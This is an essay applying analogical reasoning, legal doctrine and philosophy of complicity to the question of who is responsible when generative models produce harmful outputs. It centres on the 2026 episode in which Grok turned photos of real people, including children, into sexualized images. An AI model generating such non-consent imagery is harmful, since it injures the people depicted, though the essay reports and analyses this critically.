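# Tool analogies in arguments about responsibility for generative AI outputs

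## How an argument from analogy assigns blame

Generative models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. Some of their output is harmful, such as a false accusation against a named person, a sexual picture of someone who never posed for it, or a near copy of a copyrighted book. Most of the rules for deciding who is responsible for such harm were developed for older technologies. Lawyers, companies and commentators therefore compare the model to a pen, a camera, a photocopier, a gun, a piece of encryption software or a newspaper, and apply the rule for that thing. The choice of comparison matters because the rules differ. For example, a newspaper can be liable for printing a libelous letter from a reader, but a pen manufacturer is not liable for what its customers write.

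The maker is the company that trains and releases a model. The provider, often the same company, runs the model as a service. The user writes the request, or prompt, and receives the output.

In January 2026, when people complained that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing indecent pictures, an X user who posts as DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok is "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". The post went on, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does" (IANS, *Using Grok to make illegal content will result in same consequences*). By July, xAI had made the same argument in a court complaint against one of its own users, calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*).

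Written out in full, the pen argument has five parts:

1. A source case, the familiar thing whose rule the speaker borrows: someone writes something bad with a pen.
2. A rule of responsibility for that case: the writer answers for the words, and the pen does not.
3. A reason for the rule: the writer decides what the words are.
4. A claimed likeness to the target case, the new thing to be judged: Grok "works the same way".
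5. A borrowed verdict: the user answers for the picture, and Grok does not.

Set out like this, the argument has some gaps. Nobody blames pens, because pens are objects, but the complaint about Grok was about xAI, and nobody proposed punishing the chatbot itself. To defend xAI, the rule has to cover pen manufacturers, whom the post never mentions, and the reason has to explain why they are not to blame.

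The likeness between Grok and a pen is also weaker than the argument needs. According to the full text in Business Today's *'Anyone using Grok to make illegal content will...'* (2026), what a user gets from Grok "depends a lot" on what the user puts in. What a pen writes depends entirely on its holder, but "a lot" leaves room for someone else to contribute to Grok's output, and the dispute is about that contribution.

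The argument concludes both that the user is responsible and that the supplier is not. A person can accept the pen comparison as proof of the user's guilt and still think that xAI shares it, since two people can be fully to blame for one harm. Musk asserted only the user's responsibility when he replied to the post that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". He also compared using Grok to uploading, which differs because an uploader already has a finished picture, whereas someone who prompts Grok may have only a description of one.

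### Likeness, difference and relevance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. The resemblance can support the conclusion but never make it certain, and how much support it gives varies enormously from one argument to the next.

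The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. The comparison between Grok and a pen therefore depends on whether the relation between a person and the marks that the person causes to appear is the same in both cases. The physical differences between a plastic tube and a program in a data centre don't count against it.

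In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing analogies as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The Stanford entry illustrates her method with a 1785 argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets have inhabitants. The left column lists Earth's properties: it orbits the sun, has a moon, turns on its axis, is subject to gravity, and supports life. The right column lists matching properties for Mars, except for the last, which Reid infers. Hesse called the matches between columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect properties within a column, such as having a moon and supporting life. Reid's table has many horizontal relations but almost no vertical ones. He doesn't explain why having a moon would make a planet more likely to have inhabitants, so the matches give his conclusion little support.

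Three further terms, which the entry traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes, classify the contents of such a table. The positive analogy consists of the accepted similarities, such as the fact that neither the pen nor the model produces anything harmful until a person uses it. The negative analogy consists of the accepted differences. *Blame Everyone for Grok's Perverted Porn Problem*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, gives an example when it compares Grok to a hammer and finds the comparison imperfect, because it is hard to build a hammer that cannot serve as a murder weapon but relatively easy to stop most people from making deepfake pornography with Grok. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the source but not yet settled for the target. For example, a person who writes a libel with a pen has chosen every word of it, but whether a person who prompts a model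 has chosen the harmful part of the output remains open until someone looks at the prompt.

The strength of an analogy depends on whether the similarities and differences are relevant to the conclusion, not just on how many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in 1964. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans and the relation "is congruent with" among line segments share their formal properties. Each holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and passes along a chain. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but the shared properties give no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too. Differences must also be relevant, so listing twenty ways in which Grok is unlike a pen does not by itself weaken the comparison. According to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference,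 and judging relevance requires knowledge of the particular subject.

Hesse proposed three conditions for relevance in scientific analogies. The two things must share observable properties, the relations between properties within the source must be causal, and the known differences must not include any of the source's essential properties or causal relations. Critics find the first two conditions too strict, since mathematicians reason well by analogy without meeting either. The second condition also has to be adapted for arguments about blame, where a justification, rather than a cause, links the facts about pens to the rule about writers. The justification is that writers answer for their words because they choose them. The third condition needs hardly any change. If the target lacks the fact that justifies the rule, the analogy fails, however many similarities there are.

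### How judges reason from likeness

Courts have reasoned this way for centuries, and have had to do so carefully because a bad comparison can lose someone a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes it from reasoning by precedent. A precedent governs later cases that are the same in all relevant respects, and a lower court must follow it. Judges use an analogy when the new case falls outside every precedent but resembles one. The analogy does not bind them. They weigh it with other considerations, and a comparison that one court has rejected may reappear in a different case.

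Whether two things are alike depends on the issue. Knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. A generative model might resemble a photocopier when the complaint is that it reproduced a novel, but not when the complaint is that it invented a criminal record. Distance also matters. An article abstract on the website Private Law Theory distinguishes close analogies, which draw on other branches of the same legal doctrine, from distant ones. A copyright ruling about video recorders is fairly close to a copyright claim about a model's output, but far from a libel claim about the same model.

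On the widely shared view that the encyclopedia reports, the justification for the earlier decision determines whether a resemblance counts. Its example comes from the law of rape. Suppose the courts have held that a woman's consent is void if the man obtained it by impersonating her husband. Whether the same holds for a man who impersonates her boyfriend depends on the reason for that ruling. If the reason is that she agreed to intimacy with one particular person, the ruling applies to boyfriends too. If the reason is that the deception led her into adultery, an act of a different kind from the one she agreed to, it does not.

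English and Scottish cases on careless manufacture show how courts have used analogy to assign blame for harm caused by objects. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and she had no chance to examine the contents first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to engineers whose negligent repair had caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects. The courts compared the cases by whether the victim could have discovered the danger, so the principle covered the lift repair but not the crane, even though a factory-made crane looks more like a bottled drink than a repair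 does.

The reason behind a rule may also be too weak to justify extending the rule to new cases. Common-law courts long held that a husband could not commit rape against his wife. By the twentieth century lawyers increasingly regarded the rule as archaic, and nobody suggested applying it to unmarried couples who lived together, although their households were much like those of married couples. Anyone who applies a rule about guns or newspapers to generative models has to be ready to defend that rule in the cases it already covers.

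Legal theorists disagree about what gives analogies their force. Some, including Cass Sunstein, say it comes from principles that explain and justify a whole body of decided cases. Others say it comes from the reasons that favoured the result in the earlier case, without any such principles. The disagreement makes little difference for analogies to pens and other tools, because on both accounts an analogy works by applying the earlier case's justification to the new one.

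A tool analogy therefore holds only if the reason behind the source rule also applies to the target case. Checking this requires naming the rule, finding the reason that courts or moral philosophers give for it, and seeing whether the facts that reason depends on are also true of generative models. Many rules have more than one reason, so an analogy may hold for one reason and fail for another. It may also hold for some models and fail for others. A failed analogy does not by itself show who is to blame. If Grok turns out to be relevantly unlike a pen, xAI loses one argument for its innocence, but its critics still have to show that it is responsible.

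### Four kinds of liability

"Answers for" can refer to different kinds of responsibility, so a conclusion about blame drawn from an analogy is only as clear as the kind of responsibility it involves. Direct liability is legal responsibility for one's own wrongful act, such as publishing a libel. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrongful act, so it requires another wrongdoer.

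Negligence and strict liability differ in whether they require fault. A person is liable in negligence if they fail to take reasonable care and so harm someone they owed that care, as the ginger-beer manufacturer did. Under strict liability, the injured person need not prove carelessness or bad intent, only that the defendant did or sold a certain kind of thing and that this caused harm. Defective products are the usual example.

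The pen argument, if it succeeds, shows at most that xAI does not itself write or draw what users ask for. That would answer a charge of direct liability, but it would leave open whether the company contributed to a user's wrongdoing or was careless about what it sold.

Legal liability is different from moral blame. A firm can be strictly liable for a defect that no amount of care would have revealed, even though it did nothing blameworthy. It can also behave badly without breaking any law. Whether a supplier deserves moral blame for what a customer does depends on what it knew, what it intended and what it could have prevented. A court's reasons for a rule may have little to do with any of these, since some legal rules exist to spread costs or to protect a useful trade.

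### How an output comes about

Whether a reason for assigning blame carries over from a tool to generative AI depends on how outputs are generated, and especially on who makes which decisions. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain of eight stages, from the human works that a model learns from to the adjustments that developers make after release. The paper is about American copyright law, but the stages are the same for any other complaint.

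Building a generative AI model begins with books, photographs, software and other works, which people convert into digital files and compile into training datasets. The maker chooses a design for the model and runs a training algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until they capture patterns in the data. The result is a general-purpose base model. The same company or a different one may then adapt it to a purpose by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. In what Lee and colleagues call alignment, developers rate prompts and outputs and use the ratings to adjust the model again for helpfulness, safety or compliance with the law.

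At this point the model is still, in their phrase, "an inert artifact", and someone has to build it into a service. The provider usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions sent with every user's request. The provider may also have software rewrite the request before the model processes it.

Then the user types a prompt and the model produces an output, partly by chance. A language model computes a probability for each fragment of text that could come next. The software picks one at random, favoring likelier fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless output one time and a harmful one the next, without anyone having chosen the difference. Finally, separate programs called filters can check the prompt or the output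 and block what the provider has decided to exclude.

Control over these stages depends on how the maker releases the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

| Stage | Who controls it in a hosted model | Who controls it in an open-weight model |
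|---|---|---|
| Training data and first training | Maker | Maker |
| Fine-tuning | Maker or provider, sometimes customers within limits that the provider sets | Maker before release; after that, anyone with a copy |
| System prompt and rewriting of requests | Provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Prompt | User | User |
| Random draw | Nobody picks the result; the provider decides how much chance to allow | Nobody picks the result; whoever runs the copy decides how much chance to allow |
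| Filters | Provider | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove them |
| Cutting off a user | Provider | Nobody, once the user has a copy |

For a hosted model, the company controls most of what shapes the output. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, uses this to argue that Grok is not a neutral tool. Companies choose their training data, and OpenAI, for one, removed pornography from the data for its image generator DALL-E. They also write the system prompts and sometimes rewrite users' requests, in which case the picture is generated from words the user didn't write. Salvaggio concedes that companies have less control over the response to any single prompt than over the range of possible responses. That seems right, and it makes the company's position unusual compared with that of older toolmakers. A pen manufacturer, for example, controls neither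 the range of things people can write with its pens nor any particular sentence they write.

The maker of an open-weight model makes its last effective decision when it releases the model. Before then, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests, though someone with a copy may be able to train the refusals away. After release, it cannot watch or stop people who run their own copies. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service has a provider's powers over its own customers, but none over people who run copies elsewhere.

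Blame then depends largely on the source of the wrong-making feature, the property that makes the output wrongful. Someone who asks for a nude picture of a named colleague has put that property into the prompt. If someone instead asks for a short biography of the same colleague and the model invents a fraud conviction, the accusation comes from the model's weights and random sampling, and the user may be the first to believe it. An analogy that suits the picture may therefore be quite wrong for the biography, even if the same model produced both.

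Lee and colleagues similarly argue that courts should "beware of metaphors that provide too-easy answers" to hard problems. They point out that "generative AI" covers an ecosystem of products that differ in design, training data and how people get access to them, and that companies and users make choices with legal consequences throughout the supply chain. They decline to say who should be liable. Their warning applies to xAI's critics as much as to its defenders. Calling a model a publisher or a pen doesn't settle who is responsible if nobody has checked which stage of the chain produced the harm and who controlled that stage.

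Some of the metaphors are already part of the technical vocabulary. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) discusses the word "memorize", which engineers use when a model can closely reproduce parts of its training data. An actor memorizes a script on purpose, but a model has no purposes, and its training treated the passages it can reproduce no differently from the ones it cannot. Someone who takes the word literally may think the program intends to copy, which is the opposite mistake to seeing it as nothing but a pen. Cooper and colleagues do not want to give up metaphors, though. They think that working out where a comparison fails can clarify the thing being described. The pen comparison fails at the words "depends a lot", where we need to find out how much of the harmful content the user supplied.

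## When a supplier shares the blame for what a user does

Suppose the user did choose the harmful content, by asking a model for a nude picture of a named colleague. The user is to blame for the picture, but the supplier (the maker, the provider or both) may be to blame as well. People were selling things to customers who misused them long before AI. Philosophers discuss this problem as complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly or intentionally contributing to someone else's wrong.

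### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom, and the epistemic condition, or knowledge condition, requires that they were suitably aware of what they were doing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave one well-known statement of this view in 1998. However, some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record, and a few deny that there is a separate knowledge condition.

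A supplier usually meets the control condition for its own act of supplying, even though a shopkeeper doesn't hold the knife and a company doesn't type the prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a standard notion of control, on which a person controls an action if they could have done otherwise. A shopkeeper who could have refused to sell a knife therefore controlled the sale. How far she controlled the stabbing depends on what a refusal would have achieved. She could have prevented it if the buyer had no other way to get a knife, but probably not if the shop next door sold knives too.

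Suppliers can also lose control over what they supply. A shopkeeper loses it when the buyer leaves the shop, and the maker of an open-weight model loses most of it when it publishes the weights. That doesn't excuse a bad decision to publish. A drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him because he had control when he started drinking. Philosophers call this tracing. It is less necessary for a hosted model, because the provider can still block a picture after the user has asked for it.

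The knowledge condition is harder to apply. In the encyclopedia's main example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. To be blameworthy, it seems he must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, and what might result, and perhaps also of some alternative. Sellers nearly always know that they are selling and that they could refuse, but they often don't know what the buyer will do.

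Philosophers disagree about how specific this awareness has to be. Some think John must have believed that exactly the kind of event that occurred might result, while others think he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. The disagreement matters for companies that serve the public, because they can predict misuse in general without predicting its form. A company that expects people to abuse its model somehow, but has never thought of fake nudes, meets only the looser standard. After the complaints of January 2026, xAI would meet both, because people had told it what kind of picture Grok was producing.

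A supplier can share the blame even without proof that the user will do harm. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man named Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. Dorfman had no good reason to believe the powder was arsenic, so he didn't strictly know it, but he believed it and was right. He is as much to blame as if he had known. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper who believes a customer's threat and still sells him a knife can't excuse herself by saying the evidence was weak.

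A supplier's ignorance is usually no excuse, or only a partial one, if the supplier is to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse that causes the ignorance a "benighting act". John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it, and a company might release a model without testing what it will draw. Michael Zimmerman and others use this idea to argue that we should blame people much less. They say the earlier lapse is itself blameworthy only if the person was aware at the time of doing wrong, and a person who skips the booklet may not have been. Critics reply that if blame required conscious awareness, people could escape it by deliberately not thinking about what they were doing. They also point out that most of us would blame a babysitter who forgets about a baby's allergy and feeds it the wrong food. The critics' case seems stronger still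 against a company, which can assign people to think about how customers will use its product.

### Doing harm and enabling it

Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill onto a hiker does harm. Someone who sees the boulder rolling and stands still, though they could stop it, merely allows harm. Philosophers often use "enabling" for removing an obstacle to a harmful process already under way, such as driving away a cart that was holding the boulder back. A shopkeeper who supplies someone with the means to do harm enables it in a broader sense.

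According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. How to classify enabling harm is less settled. Philippa Foot put removing an obstacle to harm in the same moral class as allowing harm, but Jeff McMahan thinks many such cases are as bad as doing harm. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland observe in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that moral philosophers have normally treated doing and allowing as covering every case, while psychologists have studied "enable" as a concept distinct from "cause".

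There are two main reasons to think that supplying the means for harm is less grave than inflicting it. First, the harm originates with someone else. A knife sale injures nobody unless the buyer decides to stab someone, and the victim's complaint is then mainly against the buyer. Second, a strict duty never to enable harm would restrict our lives far more than a duty not to inflict it. Almost anything a person sells, teaches or repairs could help somebody do wrong, but most people can easily avoid injuring anyone themselves.

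Both reasons support a comparison only between acts that are otherwise alike. They don't show that enabling harm is minor. A dealer who knowingly arms a massacre, for example, does something far worse than a person who carelessly breaks a stranger's finger. It is also doubtful that all AI suppliers merely enable harm. When someone uses a hosted model to make a fake nude, the provider's own computers generate the picture, and this seems more like producing the harmful image than selling a tool for producing it.

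### Two accounts of complicity

The philosopher Christopher Kutz developed his account of complicity for harms that many people cause together. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about one of his talks, describes two common assumptions that cause trouble in such cases. We assume that people are accountable for a harm only if they affected whether it happened, and only if they could have controlled whether it did. But in a large group, it may be true of each member that the harm would have happened without them. Kutz's example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, where the absence of any one airman would hardly have changed the result.

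Kutz's solution is to base accountability on what people intend. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* explains his term "participatory intentions" as individual intentions with a collective content, so each airman intends to do his part in something they are doing together. Kutz's Complicity Principle, quoted in Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, makes people accountable for a wrong in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make". Courts have sometimes taken a similar view. Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) describes an American case of 1894 in which four brothers set out to kill a man and the defendant stopped a telegram that would have warned him. The prosecution couldn't prove that the warning would have saved the victim, but the court still found the defendant guilty of murder.

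Lawford-Smith objects that the principle spreads accountability too widely. She imagines that Manu's workmates plan to play rugby in a park and that he helps, without their knowledge, by driving picnickers off the pitch: he shouts at them, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Since Manu acts as a participant in the game, the principle as Kutz words it seems to make the players accountable for the spitting too, which is hard to believe. The principle could be limited so that helpers answer for the group but not the reverse. This would matter little in disputes about suppliers, which usually concern whether the helper answers for the main wrongdoer.

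A more serious difficulty with using the principle against suppliers is that most of them don't participate in their customers' projects. A shopkeeper wants to sell knives and has no part in what customers plan to do with them. But the principle states only one way of becoming accountable, so a supplier it doesn't cover may still be to blame on some other ground.

Lepora and Goodin offer such a ground in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). In their later summary, *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or at least potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They distinguish it from joint wrongdoing, such as robbing a bank together, where everyone is a principal and bears full responsibility. They also distinguish it from acts that contribute nothing to the wrong, such as pardoning a crime long past. To count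 as complicit, they say, a person must contribute voluntarily and knowingly but need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. For moral responsibility, it is enough that the person could and should have known, meaning that they could have discovered the facts and ought to have spent the time and effort to do so.

How much blame a complicit person deserves then depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, writes the relation as a formula:

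blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness here means how bad the main wrong is. Responsibility depends on acting voluntarily, knowing that one is contributing, and knowing that the main act is wrong. If any of these is missing, the person has no responsibility and deserves no blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Shared purpose is counted separately, so a person who helps without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame.

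Contribution has six parts, and Lepora and Goodin suggest taking a weighted average of them. The most important for suppliers is centrality, meaning how large and how essential the contribution was. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security for an assassin makes an essential contribution if the killing could not have happened otherwise. A backup assassin who never fires is only potentially essential. The other parts are how close the contribution was to the harm, whether the contributor could undo it, whether it was repeated, how much the contributor helped with the planning, and how much the two parties responded to each other.

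The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Nobody has a way to measure these quantities, and Lawford-Smith finds the whole framework "not particularly easy to apply". The second term also leaves out badness, so sharing the purpose of a petty theft would, oddly, add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a murder, unless the score for shared purpose already accounts for the seriousness of the wrong. Still, the formula shows which facts matter and which of them can reduce the blame to nothing.

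### A shopkeeper sells a knife

An example shows how the two accounts work. A shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a man she has never seen, and he stabs his neighbor with it. In a second version, he tells her he is going to stab his neighbor, and she believes him but sells him the knife anyway. In a third, he returns every Monday for a new knife, having stabbed someone with the last one, and she keeps selling to him. The table applies Lepora and Goodin's formula to a single stabbing in each version, along with two variants. The scores, from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

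| Sale | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a stranger | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| To a man who has announced his plan | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The same, but she also wants the neighbor hurt | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The same, but he forces her to hand over the knife | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| To the same man every week | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

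Under both accounts, the shopkeeper isn't to blame for selling the knife to the stranger. She contributed to the stabbing, and the knife may even have been essential to it, but there was nothing she should have found out, and she took part only in the sale.

The accounts diverge once the man has announced his plan. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the seller is now to blame, because she knows what she is contributing to and could refuse. Hoping that he will lose his nerve doesn't clear her. If there are other knife shops in the street, her contribution is less essential and her blame is smaller, but not zero. Kutz's principle doesn't obviously apply to her, because she intends to make a sale, not to play a part in a stabbing. It would apply if she hated the neighbor and picked out the sharpest blade for the job, even if the man then used a knife he already had. Kutz is therefore harder than Lepora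 and Goodin on an eager helper whose help was useless, but easier on an indifferent seller whose help mattered. Companies are surely more often indifferent than eager.

The law is also divided on whether a supplier must intend to help a crime or need only know about it. Kaiserman describes a gun trader who knows that a customer wants a gun to kill someone and sells it anyway, though she has no wish for the victim to die. In England she would be guilty of murder as a secondary party. An English judge said in a 1959 judgment that a person who sells a gun for a murder "may be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still be an accomplice. California requires intent as well as knowledge. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) reports a case in which a man told two burglars about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home, knowing what they planned. The state's supreme court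 overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that knowledge was enough, when the prosecution also had to prove that he intended to commit the burglary or to encourage or help it.

The weekly sales make the shopkeeper's position worse. She can no longer say that she didn't take the man seriously. Her contribution is also greater because she has sold to him repeatedly and he has come to rely on her. On Kutz's account, regular sales don't by themselves create a shared purpose, but they may grow into one, for example if she starts putting a knife aside for him on Sunday nights. Even if he had never announced his intentions, she should eventually have worked them out from the repeated Monday sales and the reports in the local paper.

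The provider of a hosted model is often like a shopkeeper who sees the same customers every week, because its users have accounts, come back, and may leave a record of what they asked for. The maker of an open-weight model is more like someone who sells once to a stranger. Both comparisons are imperfect. A provider with millions of users may hold a record that no employee has ever read, which raises the question of whether someone should have read it. And a maker that releases weights to everyone at once can be fairly sure that some strangers will misuse them. Lawford-Smith makes a similar calculation for shoppers who buy sweatshop clothes. If one purchase in a hundred causes the retailer to reorder, someone who makes a hundred purchases can expect to have caused a reorder, without knowing which purchase did it.

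### Blame is not a fixed sum

Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility for an outcome isn't reduced just because someone else is responsible too. If he is right, the pen defense of Grok doesn't clear xAI, because it relies on there being a limited amount of blame for each harm, so that blaming the user leaves less for the company.

Suppose two people, unaware of each other, each put a lethal dose of poison in the same cup. Each is as much to blame as a lone poisoner would be, because each did everything a lone poisoner does. So the blame for a death isn't a fixed amount to be split among the people responsible.

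It is different if each poisoner puts in only half of a lethal dose. Each then contributes less to the death, and some philosophers conclude that each is less responsible for it, though Zimmerman does not. But even if they are right, the reduction doesn't depend on the other poisoner's guilt. It would be the same if the rest of the poison had come from a corroded pipe. Kaiserman likewise thinks that someone who culpably helps to cause a harm is partially responsible for it, to a degree that depends on how much the help contributed. On that view, a supplier's blame depends on what the supplier contributed and knew, and we can't calculate it by subtracting the user's faults.

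The helper can even be more blameworthy. In an example from Lepora and Goodin, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim does. Jim's act is worse, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Lepora and Goodin conclude that each person's blame depends on their own relation to the wrong and is not directly linked to the other's.

When a court divides compensation between a user and a company, their shares don't measure moral blame. People may think of blame as a fixed sum because compensation is one. If a victim has lost $10,000, the payments should add up to $10,000, so the more one defendant pays, the less remains for the others.

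So when a user is fully to blame for a fake nude, the supplier may also be fully to blame, or partly, or not at all. The same holds in reverse, and a company's recklessness does not excuse its users. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI is more likely to lead to an abundance of responsibility than to the gap some writers fear, where nobody is responsible for a harm.

Complicity requires someone else's wrongdoing, which limits how it applies to generative models. A user who innocently repeats a model's invented claim that someone was convicted of fraud may have done nothing wrong. If so, the provider can't be complicit, and anyone who blames the provider has to find fault with the provider's own conduct.

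### The case for excusing suppliers

Kadish asks why criminal law usually requires a helper to intend the crime, when a person who kills someone directly can be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. He finds three considerations behind the rule: culpability, the protection of lawful activity, and an ethic of individual self-determination. A supplier could use a moral version of each in its own defense.

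Culpability is a matter of fairness. In Kadish's example, a bedridden man needs some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a career burglar and asks him to fetch them. He knows this is risky, and the burglar later returns and empties the safe. The man was reckless but never intended a burglary, so it seems unfair to convict him of one. Kaiserman complains that the law is often unfair to minor helpers, and cites a 1925 Alabama case under which bringing lunch to a man making illegal liquor is enough to make the helper guilty of making it. A company that supplies millions of people has a similar complaint when critics treat it as though it had itself done everything its worst customers do. This is a good argument against blaming suppliers as much as users. It doesn't show that a reckless supplier deserves no blame, since the bedridden man was still at fault for giving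 a burglar the combination.

The argument from self-determination is that adults decide for themselves what to do and are responsible for their decisions. Lawyers express a related idea when they say that one person's free, informed choice breaks the chain of causation from an earlier actor, as do gun owners when they say that tools are neutral. A shopkeeper who had to answer for what customers did with her knives would have to supervise them, questioning people who only want to chop onions. Kadish thinks this ethic is the real reason the law requires intention, but he also calls it "normatively problematic". The argument is certainly weaker once the shopkeeper knows that a customer plans to stab his neighbor. She can respect his freedom to choose and still refuse to help with this choice, and the neighbor has had no say in it.

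The remaining concern is that liability could discourage lawful supply. Cooks need knives, and if sellers had to worry about every crime a customer might commit, they would sell fewer, charge more or stop selling them. Kadish describes the danger as insecurity in the conduct of ordinary affairs. He still concludes that this concern does not rule out punishing reckless helpers in principle, but he does not recommend that the law do so.

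The more a precaution would burden people who use the product well, the more this last argument excuses a supplier for not taking it. Refusing to sell a knife to a man who has announced a stabbing doesn't affect cooks, but selling only blunt knives would make all of them worse off. Similarly, a model filter that blocks sexual pictures of real people would barely restrict lawful users, but one that blocked every picture of a real person would also block political cartoons.

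## Pens, paint and image editors: who decides the content

A pen manufacturer couldn't install a filter like this, because a pen puts ink wherever its holder moves it, even if the result is libel. The writer is usually held responsible for the words because the pen adds nothing to their meaning. A broad nib makes thicker lines and cheap ink smudges, but if the text calls a named person a thief, the whole accusation comes from the writer.

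With paint, too, the user decides the content. Watercolor runs in ways the painter didn't plan, and painters sometimes keep the accident, but a run of color doesn't turn a landscape into a portrait. Image editors such as Adobe Photoshop are a harder case because they do more of the work. Someone who pastes a colleague's head onto another person's body can have the program match the skin tones and hide the seam. The program adds skill that makes the forgery more convincing, but the user still chose the head and the body.

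The rule fails for some very simple tools. Suppose a company sells rubber stamps engraved with the words "The mayor takes bribes". A customer who presses one onto a wall is responsible for doing so, but the company chose the words and is surely to blame as well, even though the stamp is as inert as a pen. A supplier's responsibility therefore depends on whether it had any part in the content, and it can't clear itself just by pointing out that its product is only an object and that someone else used it.

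A generative model is somewhere between the pen and the stamp. Training makes some outputs likely and others nearly impossible before a user types anything, but the maker hasn't engraved a particular accusation on the model. Whether the model is closer to the pen or the stamp can vary from one output to the next.

### The Grok episode

Around New Year 2026, people on X found that Grok would turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images without the subjects' consent. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), Musk played into and promoted the trend. As complaints mounted, X's safety account repeated Musk's warning that users would face consequences for making illegal content.

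X soon changed the product as well. In January it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers, then announced that it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

These changes count against the pen comparison. The company altered what users could get from the same prompts, all at once and without their agreement, which no pen manufacturer can do to pens it has already sold. This doesn't prove that xAI was at fault before the changes. Under Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use later repairs to prove negligence or a defect. But a court may admit them to show that the defendant had control, or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes it. A company that calls its product "subject to user control" seems to be disputing that it had control.

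Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation of X in January 2026. Both enforce laws that require large online services to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content. A service can breach this duty even if a user is wholly to blame for every picture, so the pen argument is not a defence in these investigations.

Minnesota went further by banning apps and websites that let users generate sexualized imagery of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000 for the companies behind such services, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, asked a federal court to block the law, with support from the Trump administration's Justice Department. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September,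 according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The Minnesota legislature evidently didn't accept that users alone are responsible.

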